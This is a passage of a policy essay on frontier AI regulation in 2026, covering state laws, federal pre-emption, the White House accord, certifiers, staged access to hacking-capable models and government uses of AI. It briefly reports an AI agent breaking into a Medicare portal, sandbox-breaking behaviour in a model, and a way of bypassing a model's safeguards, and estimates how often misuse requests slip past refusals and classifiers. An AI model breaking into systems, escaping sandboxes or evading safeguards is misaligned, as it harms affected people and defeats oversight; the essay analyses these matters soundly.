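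The government laboratory exceeds two of the thresholds, but this matters little because laws like these usually exempt at least some government work. It would never count as a large developer in California, since it has no revenue. A private start-up with $2 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell wouldn't count either, for the same reason, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it.

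The large company might try to escape regulation by dividing its research among five subsidiaries that each spend $800 million, so that none reaches the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic. Banking regulators check whether companies are under common control, and courts sometimes ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners. An attempt would also be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

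SB 53 deals with part of the problem by adding up the revenue of affiliates, but it does not clearly add up their computation. Suppose one subsidiary used 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's early training and another used 6 × 10^25 to finish it. On a literal reading, the model would be over the threshold, but neither subsidiary would have used enough computation to be a frontier developer. A court might well reject this reading, but a short amendment would remove the doubt.

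### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state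 laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts and notes that none of them is a statute.

Political pressure can stop a state law before it passes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with the same two thresholds as California's. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

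The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. In its original form, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Such duties are the core of the California and New York laws. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, SB 315.

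In November, just after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

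Technology companies want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association for them, argues that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses. His argument is fair for laws on chatbots or hiring, which affect thousands of firms, but weaker for frontier rules, because very few companies have trained a model with 10^26 operations and a company with $500 million in revenue is not small. New York also copied most of California's law, so a company that complies with one already meets most of the other's requirements.

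A federal minimum would leave courts with the difficult question of whether a given state law was stricter. A state might, for example, demand faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. The question may not arise soon. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that two of the three speakers at a debate on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. The third, Schruers, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

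### The White House accord

Trump has preferred voluntary agreements to federal law. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing ceremony for an order on frontier models because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The order he later signed created what officials called a voluntary collaboration with the companies, according to Fortune (2026).

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking systems they should not touch. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should read both sets of findings and make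 sure the problems are fixed.

The main weakness is that the audit findings go only to the company's own board, not to any public authority. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits either, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. If the accord had been in force when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, a good auditor might have told OpenAI's directors sooner, but the accord wouldn't have required them to tell the Australian government.

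The wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. No government lawyer would accept that wording in a binding agreement, because nobody could show that a company had violated it. The only firm promise is that the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

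Even those standards don't exist yet. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one. Fiefia raised a similar concern at the December debate, saying that Utah was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

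The accord may still do some good. A board committee that has read a damning audit can't later claim ignorance, and a future law could make the same four layers compulsory. But the accord does much less than the laws of California and New York, which require companies to report to a public authority and allow penalties for those that don't.

### Private certifiers

Private governance is a more developed version of the same idea. In Ball's proposal, the government licenses several private bodies to set safety standards for frontier developers and check that developers meet them. A developer chooses whether to take part and which body to join. A developer that is certified gains protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

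Suppose a criminal uses a company's model to break into a pension fund, and the fund's members sue the company for negligence. A certified company could answer that it had met a high standard of care, and the law would protect it, while a company that had not joined would have to defend itself in the ordinary way.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Private bodies could pay for scarce technical experts, and competition among them would show which methods of checking work best. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

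The obvious danger is capture, in which the certifier comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of mortgages and could hire a different agency if they disliked the result. The agencies gave top ratings to many bundles that later collapsed.

AI certifiers might be even more dependent on their clients, because there are so few frontier firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. If three certifiers shared six firms equally, each would have two clients, and a certifier that refused one of them a certificate could lose half its income. Competition would then favour the most lenient certifier as easily as the best one.

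Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government could, for example, cancel a lax certifier's licence, which would also end the protection of every developer it had approved, so careful developers would avoid lax certifiers. The government could also collect the fees itself and assign a certifier to each company, although that would give up some of the competition that Ball values. Either way, officials would need enough expertise to recognise bad work, and one reason for using private bodies is that government is short of expertise.

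The protection from lawsuits makes a captured certifier more dangerous than an ordinary bad auditor. A company that might have to compensate the pension fund has a reason to watch for criminals among its customers, and the certificate weakens that reason. If the certifier was careless too, the fund's members might have only the criminal to sue.

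## Who decides which users get dangerous capabilities?

Frontier developers want to keep malicious users from getting dangerous capabilities, but they can watch for criminals among their customers only while their models run on their own servers. Keeping malicious users out became harder in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model so good at hacking that they would not sell its full abilities to everyone.

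### Control over a hosted model

A hosted model handles every request on the developer's computers, so the developer can step in at several points. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers scan the conversation and block what the model should have refused. Monitoring software looks for patterns across an account's whole history, and the developer can close the account. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return.

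No single layer of protection is reliable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If classifiers caught 90% of the requests Astra didn't refuse (an invented figure), 0.85% of all requests would get through. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 8% if the developer closed the account after ten. Monitoring and identity checks therefore matter even when the model refuses nearly all such requests.

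Staged access means releasing a capability first, or only, to vetted users. The developer relaxes some safeguards for people it trusts and keeps them in place for everyone else.

A developer can control who uses a model's dangerous capabilities only if it keeps the weights, the model's trained parameters, private. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see their requests or close their account. The model still has its trained refusals, but the user can retrain it to remove them.

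### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted them all to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

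The US government used Mythos and also informally helped decide who else could. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was among the first 50 or so organisations with access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies. Officials, including David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new participants with the government. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after their dispute over military use.

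Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners worked in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

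Later that month, Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Fable 5 was available to the public, and its safeguards passed questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to selected institutions.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable and Mythos. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but argued that the method had revealed only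 minor flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

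Access has since become wider and more routine. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access that security teams can apply for. The following month the company released Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for flaws. This helps them with a particular task without giving them unrestricted use of the model. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for verified government security teams through a public-sector cloud service.

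### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI released Astra to the public with safeguards but at first limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company didn't mention any government role in choosing the testers. In June, by contrast, it had limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that government officials had approved.

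OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code, and Red is for authorised teams that test systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in a test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. A specialised model available only through Red completed 95.0%. Most of the danger from admitting the wrong user therefore lies at the Red level.

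OpenAI originally planned to extend Astra's advanced abilities to Blue users soon after the launch, but in November those users still had only the standard version. Individuals could not apply for Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. These criteria are sensible, but they leave much discretion to the company, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

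A security firm can also use the models on behalf of clients who have no access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an arrangement in which the approved partner keeps control of the model and provides services to the client. This could help a small hospital that has no security team, although the hospital would have to pay for it.

### Should the aim be to deny access or to buy time?

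Staged access can keep a capability from malicious users only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Some writers want governments to prevent such a release for as long as possible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as a clear example. They feared that a single successful attack could be catastrophic, so they proposed tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models.

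Toner accepts the danger but doubts that dangerous capabilities can be withheld for long. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Regulators can keep track of the most advanced developers because only a few organisations have huge data centres. But keeping terrorists from a particular ability means regulating more and more people, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years.

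She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch only enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The real nuclear regime never faced this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

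Anthropic's prices give a rough idea of how quickly an ability gets cheaper. In April, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. By November, the more capable Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40, or 68% less, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are an imperfect guide to what someone else would spend to build a model with the same ability.

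Toner would treat the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Society could use that time to train power company staff, put the best AI into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

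The two sides are closer than the title of Toner's essay suggests. She supports delaying open releases by months or years to lengthen the buffer, and she finds that many advocates of non-proliferation want a delay of only a year or two. She also admits that her approach could fail if AI advances very quickly or the defences are too hard to build. The two sides still disagree about what governments should plan for once the delay is over.

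### How long is the buffer?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Counting from early April, that lag would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in early August. Anthropic expected a longer wait, predicting in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (December at the earliest) and that some might release them without safeguards.

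The table shows how much time each group of defenders would have had between getting access and the ability spreading.

| Defenders | Access from | Time left if it spread in early August | Time left if it spread in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so organisations | Early April | 4 months | 8 months |
| About 150 more | 2 June | 2 months | 6 months |
| Teams applying to the expanded programme | 6 October | None | 2 months |
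| Government teams using the public-sector cloud | 30 November | None | A few days |

Some of these teams had other AI tools earlier, but the table shows that careful vetting uses up the time it is meant to provide. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the best tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

Once flaws are found, they also have to be fixed. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about two months. To fix them all by early August, they would have had to repair more than 160 a day, and their customers would still have had to install the repairs. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Four months is enough time for a large software company to fix its worst flaws, but far too little for a water company to replace old equipment.

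Epoch's figure is an average, and the lag differs between fields. Anthropic says Mythos became good at hacking because it was good at programming in general. If so, open-weight models will gain the same ability as they get better at programming, whether or not their developers want it. An ability that depends on scarce data or special training, like that of OpenAI's dedicated cyber models, may take longer to copy. In biology, some specialised design models have no lag because scientists published them openly from the start.

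An ability can also spread well before anyone can use it to do much harm. A stolen password works immediately, but a biological attack also requires materials and laboratory skill, which novices in the 2025 trial mostly lacked. A very large open-weight model may be free to download but need expensive computers to run, so a well-funded criminal group would benefit from it before an individual with a laptop.

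In 2026 RAND, an American policy research institute, criticised rules for leading developers on broader grounds. It argued that millions of models and AI agents were already spreading faster than governments could track, and that their speed, memory and ease of copying could make even ordinary intelligence dangerous. For example, an agent of modest ability might send a million convincing fraudulent emails, which vetting Mythos customers would not prevent. RAND's claim that these systems together already form a "distributed superintelligence" is much harder to support, because many weak systems do not automatically add up to a very capable one. But the more modest claim about ordinary intelligence is enough to show that governments also need defences that work whatever model an attacker uses.

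### Checks on DNA orders and cloud customers

A company that makes DNA to order can provide one such defence by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason to want it. Screening is a better long-term barrier than chatbot refusals, because someone with a downloaded model still needs physical DNA to make a virus.

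The barrier has been weak in practice, since 36 of the 38 providers in the MIT study filled the order for 1918 influenza sequence. Turning the delivered DNA into a live virus takes expertise. But voluntary screening puts careful companies at the same disadvantage as a cautious AI developer. A law that covered every provider would remove that disadvantage.

The United States came closest to such a law in 2024, when the Biden administration issued screening rules. The rules required scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that screened, so they would not have covered someone spending their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the rules within 90 days, but the officials missed the deadline.

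Cloud companies, which rent out computers, can check their customers too. They know who is paying, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but they usually can't see what the chips are calculating. Such checks could reveal an unknown group training a very large model. Like counting chips, they would do little about someone running a small open-weight one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained the most powerful models. It had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

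The June order against Anthropic is a good argument for some kind of customer check. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic didn't know who its users were, so Americans lost access too. Such checks would reduce privacy, since every customer would have to prove who they were so that a few could be stopped.

### A voluntary system with compulsory powers behind it

No American law sets out who may use a dangerous AI model. California and New York require developers to publish plans and report incidents, but let them choose their customers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom officials can help choose. The order rules out compulsory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs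 Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

The director of the NSA decides which models count, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The agency also has mixed interests, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and once defenders fix a flaw, its own hackers can no longer use it.

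Officials finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the rules covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. Calling the system de facto licensing is fair, because ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export controls to take two models off the market. Any developer deciding whether to volunteer will take that into account.

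### Private gatekeepers or political ones?

UN Today objected to the original Mythos decision because a private company had chosen who could protect themselves, with no public mandate and nobody to answer to. A hospital that Anthropic left out had no right to an explanation or an appeal. Anthropic also had a possible conflict of interest, because four of the eleven launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in it or agreed to do so. But favouritism is hard to show, because those four companies' products run much of the world's computing and an impartial official would probably have chosen them too.

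The case against letting governments choose is that they could use this power to punish a company. The administration that blocked Anthropic's expansion and recalled its models had already declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials may have been worried only about security, since they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But they gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, so nobody outside the government could tell whether the decisions were meant to protect security or punish the company.

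Well-connected companies may also have an advantage. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump delayed a broader version of the June order, reportedly because Sacks and technology leaders had called him, and later signed the narrower one. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the unpublished rules, while most open-source developers had not seen them.

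An elected government has a better claim than a company to make these decisions for its own citizens. It has no such claim over foreigners, and some European legislators described Washington's power to switch off the models as a "kill switch". Even at home, its claim is weak if it decides in secret. Companies can be compared with one another, and a security team that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, but a team that the government rejects may have nowhere else to apply.

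Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent, fair and technically sound. Congress could apply the same standard to decisions about which users get access, whoever makes them. It could require published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. Officials could still keep the details of their hacking tests secret. Appeals would have to be decided within days, because if a security team waited four months for a ruling, attackers could already have the model.

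## Do AI laws bind governments as they bind companies?

Hardly any AI law limits what the National Security Agency may do with Claude Mythos Preview. Most AI-specific laws bind companies and, in Europe, the police. Armies and intelligence services answer mainly to older rules, such as constitutions, human rights treaties and the laws of war. The private actors relevant here are frontier developers and companies that run surveillance systems, rather than malicious users.

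### Europe's exclusion follows the purpose

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A targeting system that a private contractor builds for an army is therefore exempt, but the Act does apply to a police force that uses AI to investigate burglaries.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A company that sells the same software to an army and a chain of shops must make it comply with the Act, although the army's use is exempt. If the army lends its copy to the police to find burglars, the Act covers the police.

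Member states had a legal argument for the AI Act's national security exemption, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security their "sole responsibility". But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered telephone companies to pass customers' data to its intelligence agencies, because private companies were handling the data. The court's reasoning would be much harder to apply to AI, because the AI Act's exemption covers companies as well as government agencies.

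The Act bans some uses of AI, and most of these bans apply to the police as well as to companies. For example, nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based only on a profile of their personality, or to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet.

Another ban applies only to law enforcement and covers live facial recognition in public places. The police may still use it to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the country must have a law that permits such searches, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

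The penalties are less equal. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

### A treaty that binds governments first

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day, but the convention binds only countries that have ratified it.

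The convention binds public authorities more firmly than it binds most companies. Governments that join must apply it to their public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The duties include protecting privacy, assessing risks and giving people a way to complain. For all other private actors, each government must address the risks, but it can either apply the convention's own rules or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

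A government does not have to apply the convention to work that protects its national security interests, but that work must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It has no court of its own, and governments report to a conference of its members.

### Could California regulate a federal laboratory?

A federal laboratory could train a model with enough computation to exceed the thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But under the US Constitution, a state cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not punish a post office driver for lacking a state driving licence. California would face the same objection if it demanded an incident report from the NSA.

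Private contractors have less protection from state law than the federal government itself. A state can usually apply its ordinary laws to them, as long as it does not single out federal contractors or regulate the government's work directly. Contractors run many federal laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, so a court might have to decide whether SB 53 was regulating the contractor or the weapons work.

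SB 53 still covers a company like OpenAI when it sells to the army. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so the company's safety framework does not have to address what the army lawfully does with the model. The company can also redact its published documents to protect national security.

### One camera system, three operators

Suppose a Belgian company has a camera system that identifies people as they walk past, using a database that the company keeps enlarging by copying photographs from social media. The company first uses the system in its own shopping centre to keep out shoplifters. It then runs the system in a public square for the police, who are looking for a murder suspect. Finally, an intelligence service uses it only to follow suspected foreign spies.

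| Rule | Company for itself | Company for the police | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on databases of copied photographs | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| AI Act limits on live face recognition by law enforcement | Do not apply | Apply | Do not apply |
| EU data protection law | General rules apply | Police rules apply | Does not apply |
| Council of Europe AI convention, if Belgium has joined | Depends on Belgium's declaration | Applies | Belgium may leave it out |
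| European Convention on Human Rights | Only through Belgium's duty to protect people | Applies | Applies |

The shopping centre would probably break data protection law too, because customers do not consent to face recognition by walking in. Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for a system meant to recognise people courts had barred from its shops.

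The police could search for the murder suspect if a judge approved and Belgian law allowed it, but they would need a different database. They could not use live recognition to find a pickpocket, because pickpocketing is not on the Act's list of crimes.

The intelligence service is exempt from the AI rules but must still obey Belgian law and the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had authorised it. The court left states free to use mass interception if it is independently approved from the start and later reviewed.

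Whether an AI law binds a government also depends on how the government describes its work. Preventing terrorism can be either police work or national security, so a government could try to avoid the limits on the police by giving the job to its intelligence service.

In Illinois, almost the opposite rules would apply to the same system. The state's biometric privacy law covers the company when it works for itself, but exempts state and local government agencies and their contractors when working for them. Governments still have some duties that companies do not. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, binds the police and federal intelligence agencies but not a company acting for itself.

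### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic tried to limit two government uses of AI by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her account of the negotiations rests largely on undisputed facts.

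On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

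Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to comply. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban. They said a defence contractor could still use Claude for its other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

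Hegseth made the formal designations under two procurement laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under the first law and the Constitution. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it, although a memorandum by the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, had warned that the company might disable Claude during a war. Two days after the date on that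 memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. The court held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that the law did not require a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

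In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The California injunction still blocks the first designation and other agencies' related measures, but the Defense Department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

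Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The request was still pending in the latest reports, so the exclusion remains in force as December begins.

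### Elected officials or their suppliers?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses lawful technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to suppliers keeping control over the lawful uses of vital technology. A commander needs to know before a battle whether a system will work.

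This concern is reasonable. Michael said, for example, that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one. That would be a serious problem if a missile were minutes away. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. But Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

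But these arguments mainly justify buying a different model. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is harder to say what else a government may do to a company that refuses. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the appeals court's reading could let the department use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

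On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI can do things "existing law was not written to address", as Amodei told the department. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. It did not decide whether they need one to buy similar data, and American intelligence agencies buy personal data from companies.

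Suppose an agency bought a file of location, shopping and browsing records on each of 300 million people. If an analyst needed ten minutes to read a file, reading them all would take 50 million hours, or a year's work for 25,000 people. An AI model that could read a file for five cents would do the job for $15 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could turn a legal purchase into mass surveillance without any change in the law.

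Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose and attack targets safely on its own. No American statute bans such weapons in general. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its own directives.

Anthropic was right that the law leaves gaps, but a contract is a weak way to fill them. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. A contract also lets a company's executives set limits that voters cannot change. Congress could settle both questions with a law that applied no matter which company supplied the AI.

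By November the two sides disagreed about what Anthropic was refusing. The day after the company went public, Michael complained on CNBC that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in Lin's account.

### What happens to the older checks in secret?

Even without a special AI law, judges can stop a government AI programme that is unlawful, legislators can refuse to fund one, and an inspector general can investigate a department from inside. They can do this only if they know the programme exists.

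The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records shows how secret oversight can fail. From 2006 a secret court approved the programme after hearing only the government's side. Some members of Congress knew about it but could not tell the public. In March 2013 one of them, Senator Ron Wyden, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said it did not.

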